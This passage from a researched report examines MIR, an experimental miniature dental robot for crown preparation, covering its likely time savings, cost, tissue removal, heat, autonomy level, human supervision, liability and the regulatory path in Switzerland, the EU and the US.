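In its 2024 announcement, Perceptive said it aimed to complete tasks such as crown placements in 15 minutes, instead of two visits of at least an hour each. Patients in the Colombian study had to be able to lie flat for 45 minutes, which suggests that the researchers allowed for a longer appointment. Ciriello and colleagues write that the approach dramatically shortens the procedure, but they don't report how long any of the six treatments took.

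Faster grinding may save little time. *Development and evaluation of an automated robotic system* (2026), by Fang, Liu and colleagues, reports that their robot prepared a model tooth for a full crown in 350 seconds on average, compared with 584 seconds using a preparation guide. The robot saved just under four minutes, and even an instant preparation would have saved less than ten. The robot's times also varied much less, with a standard deviation of 8 seconds against 90, which would make appointments easier to schedule.

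Robots can also be slower than people. The Tsinghua robot's planned path for one molar took 28.4 minutes, nearly five times as long as Fang and colleagues' robot needed. MIR has to change burs between grinding the top of the tooth and the sides, and its small mechanism may need light, slow cuts to keep the force down. MIR could well take longer than a dentist to grind the tooth and still shorten the treatment overall.

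Most of the time saved would come from steps other than the grinding. With a prefabricated crown, the dentist doesn't have to take an impression of the stump, make a temporary crown, or later remove it and clean off its cement. If treatment takes a single visit, the patient also needs the anaesthetic only once. But the dentist has to seat the splint, attach the robot and its cables, check its position and take everything off again. Somebody would also still have to spend several minutes on planning, though outside the appointment.

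A patient who would otherwise have a crown milled in the practice would avoid waiting while the software and dentist design it and the machine cuts it. Milling takes roughly 10 to 20 minutes, and zirconia milled soft also needs time in the furnace. Setting up MIR could take some of the time saved, and might take all of it for a glass-ceramic crown that mills in ten minutes.

### Cost

MIR has no price, and its developers haven't estimated what a treatment would cost. It would save the materials for the temporary crown and, in some cases, a whole appointment, including the staff time and the use of the room. Each patient would need a custom splint and a digital plan, and the practice would have to sterilise or replace the parts of the robot that enter the mouth. Jung lists sterilisation procedures among the things that still need development.

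Ciriello and colleagues argue that fewer appointments will lower costs and help dentists treat more people where dentists are scarce. They acknowledge that the robot must become cheaper and simpler before it can be widely used, and they leave cost-effectiveness to future trials. Training may be a small part of the expense. The Colombian dentist and staff trained for about three hours before the first patient, although Perceptive's people were there to help.

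Development is expensive too. By July 2024, Perceptive had raised $30 million and was still years from approval. The Swiss project's budget of just over two million francs has paid for a prototype, and clinical trials and approval would cost much more. A manufacturer would have to recover that money from dentists, many of whom can already fit a crown in one visit.

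## What the drilling does to the tooth

The title of the Basel engineers' paper includes the words "minimally invasive." In support of that description, Jung argues in his interview with Dental Tribune that the robot would remove only the tissue specified in the digital plan, whereas the amount a dentist removes by hand depends on eye and skill. Nyfeler adds that dentists can differ substantially.

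A dentist drilling by hand removes the tissue the plan calls for and some beyond it. A robot following the dentist's plan still removes the planned tissue, so it can save only the excess. Saving more would require a plan that removes less.

### Where the figure of 75.6% comes from

HotHardware reports that preparing a tooth for a crown by hand frequently destroys up to 75.6% of its structure, and suggests that MIR could leave more of the tooth by avoiding accidental over-drilling. The number matches the upper figure from a 2002 study of back teeth by Edelhoff and Sorensen. According to Seidel and colleagues' summary of that study, full crowns required removing 67.5 to 75.6% of the tooth structure by weight, and partial crowns, which leave some of the walls standing, required removing 35.5 to 46.7%.

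The same two researchers describe their method in a companion study of front teeth, *Tooth structure removal associated with various preparation designs for anterior teeth* (2002). They ground plastic teeth to set designs, ten teeth per design, separated the root at the enamel's lower border, and calculated the loss by weighing. The loss was about 63 to 72% for full crowns. The deepest design, for porcelain fused to metal, removed 1.4 mm from the sides, so the 75.6% figure is probably for a crown of that kind too.

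The figure therefore reflects how much a deep design requires removing rather than dentist error, so a robot given the same design would remove about as much. The percentage is also of the visible part of the tooth, not the whole tooth. Seidel and colleagues cite one study that included the root and found a 28% loss for a ceramic crown, and another that excluded the root and found 50%.

Most other estimates are lower than 75.6%. For *Comparison of coronal tooth reductions resulting from different crown preparations*, Dudley (2018) weighed plastic teeth that 76 students had prepared by hand. The average loss was 50.6% for porcelain-on-zirconia crowns and 44.3% for porcelain-on-metal crowns. *The Influence of Preparation Design in Biologically Oriented Preparation and Horizontal Preparation* cites studies with losses of about 18 to 34%. The type of crown, model tooth and method of measurement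 all differ between studies, so the word "frequently" is hard to justify.

### What a different plan would save

The 720 digital preparations by Seidel and colleagues allow a comparison of the two kinds of saving on the same molar. The table starts from a full lithium disilicate crown with a taper of 14 degrees, close to the average Abdulla and colleagues found in Dubai. All the ceramic is 1 mm thick except the thin zirconia, which is 0.5 mm.

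| Preparation | Share of visible tooth removed | Saving, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Full crown, taper 14° | 61.2% | – |
| Same crown, taper 8° | 55.3% | 5.9 |
| Same crown, taper 6° | 53.2% | 8.0 |
| Thin zirconia full crown, taper 8° | 43.0% | 18.2 |
| Partial crown, taper 8° | 27.3% | 33.9 |
| Onlay, taper 8° | 16.9% | 44.3 |

A robot could plausibly achieve the savings in the second and third rows by holding a tapered bur upright all the way around the tooth. The larger savings come from choosing a different restoration, which a dentist can already do without a robot.

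MIR's current errors could cancel much of the benefit of a better taper. In the digital models, deepening the cut at the margin from 1.0 to 1.2 mm removed up to 3.7 percentage points more of the tooth. If MIR cut 0.18 mm too deep all the way round, it could therefore cancel more than half of the taper's 5.9-point benefit.

Prefabricated crowns might save more tissue indirectly, because they favour a finish line above the gum. Seidel and colleagues found that raising the finish line from 1 to 2 mm above the enamel's lower border saved between 8.7 and 13.8 points, depending on the rest of the design. The dentist can raise the line only if the decay or old filling doesn't extend further down.

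All these percentages are for an intact tooth. A tooth that needs a crown has usually lost a good deal of tissue already, so part of what the bur removes is filling material, and the saving in healthy tissue is smaller.

### How much preparation by hand varies

Angles are the best-documented part of the variation. Seidel and colleagues cite an analysis of 285 preparations from two practices. The convergence angle ranged from 15.5 to 30.2 degrees, or a taper of about 8 to 15 degrees. A textbook would recommend the lower end of this range.

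Dentists can also remove too little tooth. Motivated by this problem, Shi, Xu and Wei (2026), in *Comparing Digital Reduction Guides and Free‐Hand Techniques for Predoctoral Crown Preparation Accuracy*, had 25 dental students prepare the same plastic front tooth twice, once freehand and once with a 3D-printed guide for checking the depth. The guide raised the average accuracy score by 1.12 points on an 11-item assessment and reduced the time by 17%, but only 64% of the students scored higher with it. Where a dentist would have cut too little, a robot following the plan would correctly remove more tooth.

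Guides are the obvious cheap alternative to a robot. In *Feasibility of 3-Dimensional Visual Guides for Preparing Pediatric Zirconia Crowns*, a laboratory study of children's crowns, operators removed less material from several surfaces when they used a visual guide. *Influence of Augmented Reality Appliances on Tooth Preparation Designs* lists older aids such as silicone guides and depth gauges. A fair test of MIR would compare it with a dentist using one of these aids as well as with a dentist working freehand.

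Nobody has yet shown that MIR removes less tooth than a dentist does. In the veneer experiment by Otani and colleagues, a much larger robot did not follow the plan more closely overall than the clinician did.

### Damage to the neighbouring teeth

A bur that passes between two touching teeth can easily nick the wrong one. *Assessment of Iatrogenic Damage to Adjacent Teeth After Applying Different Prevention Methods* (Faour, Abed and Alhouri, 2024) cites earlier studies in which this happened in 73%, 77.8% (among students) and 97% of cases. Rates this high depend on counting every visible scratch.

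Faour and colleagues examined plaster casts of 50 back teeth that students in Damascus had prepared for full crowns. The students had protected one neighbour with a thin metal band and the other with a wooden wedge. Even so, 53 of the 100 neighbouring surfaces were damaged, though only eight obviously. The study had no unprotected group, so it can't show how much the bands and wedges helped. The paper cites an earlier study that found damage in 92% of cases without protection and 76% with a metal band.

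Scratched enamel is rougher and collects more plaque, and polishing doesn't fully restore it. *Posterior composites and new caries on adjacent surfaces* cites evidence that neighbouring teeth damaged during preparation need fillings more often than undamaged ones. That evidence comes from fillings between teeth, not crowns, but the bur damages the neighbouring tooth in the same way in both cases.

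Fear of hitting the neighbouring tooth also leads operators to remove more tissue from the tooth they are preparing. According to Faour and colleagues, inexperienced students tend to lean the bur away from the neighbouring tooth, which widens the taper. A robot that could reliably avoid the neighbouring tooth without leaning the bur would protect that tooth and preserve more of the prepared one.

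Where two teeth touch, the cut must be deeper than the bur is wide, or the bur will reach the neighbouring tooth. A bur 1 mm in diameter leaves a margin of 0.5 mm in a cut 1.5 mm deep, barely more than MIR's largest reported error of 0.47 mm, and no margin in a cut 1 mm deep. Removing less tissue from the prepared tooth can therefore put its neighbour at greater risk, unless the bur is thinner. According to *Coverage Planning for Robotic Tooth Preparation in Densely Constrained Environments*, neighbouring teeth, gums and cheek are also difficult to model accurately in advance. MIR was tested on single test pieces, so the results probably provide little evidence about this risk.

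### Force

Jacobs reports a cutting force of less than 5 newtons for MIR. This single figure covers both resin and ceramic, and Jacobs doesn't give the bur speed or feed (how fast the bur advances through the material). ADA News lists measuring the force among the team's next steps, so the figure may be preliminary.

A force of 5 newtons is difficult to interpret without the bur's speed and feed. At a feed of 1 mm per second, a bur turning at 40,000 revolutions per minute advances 1.5 micrometres per turn. At 200,000 revolutions per minute it advances only 0.3 micrometres, so each turn removes a thinner layer and the force is generally lower. A robot can keep the force low on almost any material by moving slowly enough.

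Dentists usually press a high-speed bur against the tooth with about 1 or 2 newtons. MIR's limit is higher, but it may reflect a brief peak, and the typical force could be much lower. A proper comparison would measure both in the same way. *An evaluation by dental clinicians of cutting characteristics and haptic perceptions* reports a test in which 20 dentists cut cavities 2 mm deep in extracted and artificial molars mounted on a force sensor. *Perceptual Evaluation of 3D-Printed Typodont Teeth with Comparable Cutting Forces* describes a machine test of enamel, dentine and artificial teeth with a fixed speed, feed and depth, and a new bur for each specimen. Either test could be run with MIR.

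Ceramic was a sensible choice because enamel is the hardest material the bur will cut in a natural tooth. But enamel is also brittle and has a grain, and both properties affect cutting. A dentist feels the bur pass into the dentine and eases off or presses harder. MIR would keep to its programmed feed, so the force would rise or fall. Jung and Jacobs describe position sensors but mention no force sensor.

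Other groups have run into this problem. *Layered Preparation Method for Cracked Tooth Preparation Robot Based on Iso-MRR Algorithm* identifies excessive grinding force and chatter, a vibration that builds up between tool and workpiece, as obstacles for tooth-preparation robots. To address them, the robot imitates dentists by working in layers and adjusting its feed to control how much material the bur removes at a time.

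MIR's developers also planned to look for suitable milling settings. *Deriving Milling Parameters for Teeth*, a University of Basel advertisement for a student project, proposed milling real teeth on an industrial machine while measuring force and temperature. The student was to use the results, and what patients can tolerate, to work out the feed, bur speed and depth of cut.

### Vibration and noise

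Patients may feel MIR's vibration differently from that of a conventional handpiece. A dentist's hand absorbs some of the handpiece's vibration, but MIR's splint would pass the robot's vibration to every tooth it covers, and through the jawbone to the ears. So a patient could find the robot loud even if it sounded quiet to the dentist.

Jacobs writes that the team is investigating whether the robot is quiet enough for a dental practice, but gives no noise measurements. The engineers could enclose the motors, which are outside the mouth. The bur is harder to quieten because it has to spin fast against the tooth.

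### Heat and the pulp

Friction between the bur and the tooth produces heat, and the pulp has little protection against it except the dentine, which conducts heat slowly. In *Real-Time Analysis of Temperature Changes in Composite Increments and Pulp Chamber*, researchers warmed a filling with the lamp that dentists use to harden it. The far side of a 1 mm layer of dentine began to warm only after about ten seconds, and its temperature then rose by 3.3 °C. The bur thins this insulation as it cuts, so cutting too deep also exposes the pulp to more heat.

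Without adequate cooling, cutting a cavity can warm the pulp by 3 °C to more than 15 °C, according to the review *Thermal micro-insults during routine dental procedures*. Heavy pressure and worn burs add to the heat. Air alone doesn't cool the tooth enough. The review recommends a spray of air and water with at least 30 millilitres of water a minute.

The water carries off the heat of drilling, and a rough calculation shows how much is needed. The edge of a 1 mm bur at 200,000 revolutions per minute moves at about 10.5 metres per second, so each newton of drag on it produces about 10.5 watts of heat. Thirty millilitres of water a minute can carry off 10.5 watts while warming by only 5 °C, if all of it reaches the cut. In practice, the debris removes some of the heat, and some of the spray misses.

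Cutting technique also affects how hot the tooth gets. In *Infrared thermographic emissivity of heat generated during enamel versus dentin preparation*, the operator used short, light, interrupted strokes to keep the tooth cool. MIR could do something similar by lifting the bur at intervals. Its path already helps a little, because a bur circling a molar at 1 mm per second takes about half a minute to return to the same spot. But slow, light cutting also prolongs the friction, and the robot's body could block the spray. Neither Jung nor Jacobs gives a coolant flow or a temperature for MIR.

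The effect of bur type on heat is less clear. *Thermal micro-insults during routine dental procedures* describes diamond burs as typically hotter than tungsten carbide ones, but *Heat generated during dental treatments affecting intrapulpal temperature*, a 2023 review, finds the evidence contradictory.

The classic limit for warming the pulp comes from Zach and Cohen, who heated the teeth of rhesus monkeys. According to *Temperature changes in the pulp chamber and bleaching gel during tooth bleaching*, a rise of 5.6 °C caused irreversible damage in 15% of cases, 11 °C in 60%, and more than 16.5 °C in all of them.

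Both reviews of heat question this limit, and the 2023 one suggests it may have little clinical relevance. In the original figures, 85% of the pulps recovered after a rise of 5.6 °C, so the limit is not a sharp boundary. It also doesn't account for how long the heating lasts. The monkeys' teeth were healthy, whereas a tooth that needs a crown may have a pulp already inflamed by decay or earlier drilling. The limit could therefore be too strict for a brief rise in a healthy tooth and too lenient for a damaged one. It is still a reasonable design target for MIR because water cooling can keep the rise below it.

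Tests on resin and ceramic blocks can't show how drilling affects a living tooth, because the blocks have no pulp that could be injured or feel pain and no dentine to slow the heat. The natural next step would be to test MIR on extracted teeth with a temperature sensor in the pulp chamber, as the Beijing team did with its laser. Extracted teeth have enamel and dentine, but no blood flow to carry heat away and no living tissue to become inflamed. Only follow-up of treated patients can show whether the pulp survives, and it can die months or years after a crown is fitted. Perceptive checked after two weeks, which was too early to tell.

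## How much the robot does on its own, and who supervises it

MIR is automatic but hardly autonomous, like the milling machine that carves a crown from a digital file. A machine is automatic if it carries out a procedure without anyone guiding each movement, and autonomous to the extent that it also decides what to do based on what it detects around it. People design the finished shape of the tooth, and MIR moves its bur along the path that should produce it.

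Guang-Zhong Yang and colleagues published a widely used scale of autonomy for medical robots in *Science Robotics* in 2017. It has six levels, based on how much of the work and judgment stays with a person. The examples for levels 2 to 5 come from that paper, and those for levels 4 and 5 are hypothetical.

| Level | What the robot does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0, no autonomy | Follows the operator's movements | The da Vinci surgical robot, which a surgeon steers from a console |
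| 1, robot assistance | Guides or restrains the tool while the operator stays in continuous control | Yomi, which holds the dentist's implant drill to the planned position and angle |
| 2, task autonomy | Carries out a task that the operator has specified and started | A robot that sews a row of stitches where the surgeon has marked it |
| 3, conditional autonomy | Works out how to do a task, and a person chooses or approves the strategy | A powered artificial leg that senses how its wearer wants to move |
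| 4, high autonomy | Makes medical decisions while a doctor supervises | A robot in the position of a surgical trainee |
| 5, full autonomy | Performs a whole operation without a person | A robot surgeon |

Robots low on the scale can be very useful. The da Vinci, for example, was used in more than 3.1 million procedures in 2025, according to MedDeviceGuide's *Robotic Surgery Devices*.

Dentistry also has an experimental robot near the bottom of the scale. *Haptic bilateral teleoperation system for free-hand dental procedures* (Pagliara, Petrone and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot arm that copies the movements of a stylus in the operator's hand. A camera on the arm shows the tooth, and the stylus pushes back when the instrument touches something. The software filters out hand tremor and limits the contact force, but the operator decides every movement. The researchers have tried it only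 on a dental model.

MIR belongs at level 2. In the intended treatment, a dentist would specify the cut and start the robot, which would then grind without anyone steering it. The prototype can't detect where the tooth is or what it is made of. The planned sensors and camera wouldn't necessarily raise the level. They could make the robot more accurate, for example by letting it correct its bur by 0.1 mm to get back to the planned path, but a person would still choose that path.

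Some descriptions make MIR sound less autonomous than this, and others more. Nyfeler calls it "remote-controlled", which fits the motors outside the mouth but could suggest that a dentist steers the robot with a joystick. Decisions in Dentistry's *Meet the Miniature Robot That Could Transform Crown Preparation* describes a device designed to scan the tooth as well as prepare it. In Jacobs's account, the scan is a separate step at the first appointment, before anyone attaches the robot.

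### No machine learning in the published accounts

The published accounts of MIR don't mention any machine learning, although the robot has circulated as AI news. These accounts include ADA News' summary of the scientific paper and the announcements from Basel and Zurich.

As described, MIR uses conventional robotics methods that don't require it to learn from data. Software turns the planned surface into a path for the bur, then uses the mechanism's equations to convert that path into motor angles. The University of Basel's 2024 student project on controlling MIR is consistent with this, because it dealt with planning and following milling paths.

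Jung does call MIR an "intelligent clinical assistant" in his interview with Dental Tribune, but he is describing what he hopes it will become.

### Where AI enters the same treatment

AI has a clearer role in designing the crown. Technicians usually start from a standard tooth shape in a software library and adjust it by hand until it suits the patient. Kunwar, Parajuli and colleagues (2026), in *From Full and Partial Intraoral Scans to Crown Proposal*, automate much of that work. Their system, published in May, takes an intraoral scan and the number of the tooth that needs a crown, and proceeds as follows:

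1. A neural network sorts the scan into one of five types: full upper jaw, full lower jaw, or the left, right or central part of a jaw.
2. The software turns the scan to a standard orientation by matching it to a template of that type. This takes about 5 seconds for a full jaw and 7.5 seconds for part of one.
3. A second network labels every small patch of the surface as gum or as one of 16 kinds of tooth.
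4. The software describes each neighbouring and opposing tooth by a list of 256 numbers that captures its shape. It searches a public collection of scans for the jaw whose teeth match best, takes the tooth in the relevant position, and picks the most similar crown from a library.
5. It moves the library crown onto the prepared tooth and rotates it to follow the curve of the dental arch.
6. It enlarges or shrinks the crown in steps of 1% until it just touches the neighbouring teeth, then makes it 1% smaller. On back teeth it also lowers any cusps that would hit the opposing teeth.

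The whole process takes 2.5 to 3.5 minutes on one graphics processor. A clinician then trims the crown's edge to the finish line, checks the contacts and finishes the surface. The researchers informally timed this work in only one case, and it took another 3 minutes 40 seconds. They cite estimates that a technician takes 15 minutes to an hour to design a crown.

The first network classified 94.2% of 240 test scans correctly. For the second, Kunwar and colleagues used the Dice score, which measures how well the computer's labels overlap with those of human annotators:

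2 × correct patches ÷ (2 × correct patches + wrongly included patches + missed patches).

On 41 partial scans with at least one prepared tooth, the average score for that tooth was 0.947 (a perfect match scores 1), and the software placed its centre an average of 0.27 mm from the true centre. But when the software mistook a left-hand scan for a right-hand one, the score fell to 0.08.

These results concern finding the teeth and provide little evidence of whether the crowns are good. Kunwar and colleagues show finished examples but give no measurements of fit. The last step also shrinks the crown by 1%, which leaves a gap of about 0.05 mm on each side of a crown 10 mm wide. Dentists normally want neighbouring teeth to touch so that food doesn't collect between them, so the clinician would have to correct this.

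The system also assumes the conventional order of treatment. It orients the crown by the surface of the ground tooth, so it needs a scan taken after the grinding. For a crown made in advance, someone could give it a scan in which the planned stump replaces the natural tooth. Kunwar and colleagues haven't tested this, but it seems feasible because the software only needs a surface.

AI suits designing the crown better than grinding the tooth, at least for now, because a technician can reject a bad design without harm to the patient, while a bad cut is permanent.

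### What supervision would involve

Jung told Dental Tribune that qualified dental personnel must supervise robotic treatment. He expects MIR to take over repetitive, standardised tasks and leave the dentist more time for diagnosis, planning and talking to patients, but he doesn't see it as a replacement for the dentist. The developers haven't published a procedure for supervising it.

The dentist would have to do most of the supervision before the bur starts, because MIR follows its plan whether or not the plan is sensible. The dentist has to check the depth over the pulp, the position of the finish line and the direction in which the crown will slide on, and confirm that the file belongs to the right patient and tooth. The splint offers some protection, because one made for another patient wouldn't seat properly, but the dentist couldn't tell from its fit that somebody had marked the wrong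 tooth.

Watching the cut is harder because the robot is much wider than the tooth and hides most of it. The planned camera could help, and the dentist could also inspect the tooth when the bur is changed between cutting the top and the sides.

The dentist also needs a way to stop the robot at once, such as the foot pedal in Perceptive's study. But if the bur heads the wrong way at 1 mm per second and the dentist takes one second to notice and react, it cuts 1 mm too far, which is twice the depth of the thinnest zirconia preparation. Human supervision can therefore prevent large accidents, but the robot needs automatic limits to prevent small errors. For example, the controller could halt the bur whenever its measured position strays more than 0.1 mm from the plan. This would require the position sensors planned for MIR.

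Stopping safely also takes more than cutting the power. If the bur stops moving forward but keeps spinning against the tooth, it goes on heating one spot. A good stop would lift the bur clear along a path it has already cut. The patient can't speak with the robot in place, so they should have a stop button too.

If MIR breaks down halfway, the dentist has to remove it and finish by hand. This is ordinary work for a dentist, but the prefabricated crown would probably be useless, because few people could match the planned walls to within a tenth of a millimetre. The patient would need a temporary crown and a second visit after all. So the practice has to keep its conventional equipment, and its dentists have to maintain their skill at grinding teeth by hand, even if the robot normally does it.

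Pagliara and colleagues argue that autonomous dental robots still need better perception and better ways of handling the unexpected, so a person must operate them as well as supervise. They have an interest in this view, since they built a robot that needs an operator. But they are right that touch is important in dentistry, and a dentist who supervises MIR doesn't feel the bur against the tooth.

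Press coverage has raised similar doubts. KOTA Radio's *Would you trust a tiny dental robot?* (2026), a republished Fox News column, argues that MIR needs to track its position better before anyone should trust it near a real tooth. It points out that a mouth, unlike the laboratory, involves saliva, movement, nerves and an anxious patient. The trade site Dentistry.co.uk, in *Could a tiny intraoral robot make two-visit crown preparation a thing of the past?*, calls dental robotics "largely experimental".

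### Who is responsible for a bad cut

Supervision also affects who is to blame when something goes wrong. If the dentist approves a plan that cuts into the pulp and the robot follows it exactly, the fault is mainly in the plan. The manufacturer bears more of the responsibility if the plan was sound and the robot strayed from it. Blame for a badly seated splint could be shared, since a laboratory may have printed it and the dentist put it on.

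To tell these cases apart, investigators would need the approved plan, a log of the robot's movements and a scan of the finished tooth. A log from the present prototype would record only what the motors did, so it would look normal even if the bur had bent or the robot had slipped.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, expressly counts software as a product. Under it, a patient could claim against a manufacturer for a defect in the robot's control software as well as in its mechanism. The dentist would still have a duty to treat the patient competently.

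### Decay deeper than the scan showed

Suppose a dentist scans a molar and plans to remove 1 mm from one side. The dentist would normally have removed any decay first, but some went unnoticed and reaches 1.6 mm into the tooth at that point. The scan records only the surface, so it doesn't show this decay.

If decay reached 1.6 mm into the tooth, MIR would grind away the planned 1 mm and move on, leaving 0.6 mm of decay behind a smooth wall. Softened dentine resists the bur less than sound dentine, so the cutting force would probably drop, but the robot has no force sensor. The motors might also draw slightly less current, though friction in the flexible shafts would make the change hard to measure, and the developers haven't described using current to detect decay.

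Better position sensors wouldn't help in this case, because the bur would be exactly where it should be. The crown would fit the planned surface perfectly, so its fit wouldn't reveal the decay either. Once the dentist had cemented the crown, the decay would be hard to see even on an X-ray, since metal and zirconia block most of the rays.

So someone has to examine the stump before the crown goes on. A dentist can recognise decay by its colour and by its softness under a probe. The dentist could then remove the remaining 0.6 mm by hand and fill the hole, as long as the decay had not reached the finish line or the pulp.

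A more autonomous robot could in principle handle the case itself, but it would have to recognise the decay, stop, work out a new shape and ask the dentist to approve it, which would put it at about level 3. It would also have to take into account that the crown has already been made. Removing decay, which Jung mentions as a possible later use of the technology, would be a much bigger step than it sounds, because decay has no planned surface for a robot to follow.

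### From the laboratory to patients

Nyfeler reports that Rauter is confident MIR will one day pass its test in the clinic. Jung says the remaining tasks include sterilisation protocols and software for planning, control and integration into clinical practice.

Dental practices typically sterilise handpieces with steam at about 134 °C. MIR's joints have narrow gaps where saliva, blood and ground tooth could lodge. If its flexible shafts resemble the coiled wire ones of the laser robot, they would be difficult to clean too. Sensors and a camera will make sterilisation harder, because electronics have to withstand the heat or sit behind a sealed cover. The developers could make some parts disposable, but each treatment would then cost more. The splint doesn't need to be sterilised for reuse, since each patient gets a new one.

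Neither Jung nor Jacobs has announced a date for tests on extracted teeth, animals or patients. An animal study could show how living pulp reacts to the robot's cutting, but it would reveal little about how well the robot fits human jaws.

A Swiss trial on patients would need approval from an ethics committee and from Swissmedic, the national agency for medicines and medical devices, because MIR isn't yet an approved product. To sell it in the EU, a manufacturer would need a CE mark under the Medical Device Regulation of 2017, which sorts devices by risk into classes I, IIa, IIb and III. Powered dental handpieces are normally in class IIa, and devices that deliver energy in a potentially hazardous way are in class IIb. MIR would probably be in one of these two classes.

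In either class, an independent organisation called a notified body must assess the device before it goes on sale. The manufacturer must supply clinical evidence and, for reusable parts, instructions for cleaning and sterilising them. Switzerland's rules closely follow the EU's, and the country accepts devices with a CE mark, so Swissmedic wouldn't issue a separate marketing approval.

### The American draft guidance

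In September 2026 the FDA published a 50-page draft on what companies should include when they apply to sell robotically assisted surgical devices. Its topics include control of the instrument's motion and position, delays in the system, software, cybersecurity, sterilisation, clinical data and training (Kelly, 2026, *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots*). Nearly all of them apply to MIR. Cybersecurity matters because a robot that follows its plan blindly would also follow one that somebody had tampered with.

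It is less clear whether the FDA's draft guidance would formally cover a tooth-preparation robot. *FDA shares draft guidance for cardiovascular surgical robots* (Fornell, 2026) describes it as covering robotic systems of all types, but the guidance's title refers to surgical devices, and the FDA regulates dental drills under its rules for dental equipment. The agency would probably ask MIR's manufacturer similar questions either way.

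The FDA's draft guidance may still change, and even the final version wouldn't be legally binding. Industry and patient groups have asked the agency to limit the cybersecurity requirements and clarify what it expects from animal tests and simulations, according to *Key groups ask FDA for limits, flexibility in robotic surgery device guidance* from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that surgical robots are among the agency's guidance priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

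The FDA has more experience with robots that clinicians control than with autonomous ones. It has authorised more than 50 robotic systems, according to RAPS's *FDA robotic medical device workshop focuses on safety and promise of autonomous*, and it cleared the implant robot Yomi in 2016. Yomi guides a drill that the dentist controls, while MIR would grind the tooth by itself.

On 2 and 3 December 2026 the FDA held a public workshop on robots that work autonomously or under remote control, to gather experience that could help it weigh their benefits and risks. The notice, *Evaluating Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous Capabilities* (2026), refers broadly to robotic devices "designed to interact with patients", which would include one that grinds teeth. MIR's developers haven't announced plans to sell it in the United States, so Perceptive is likely to face questions about these benefits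 and risks first.
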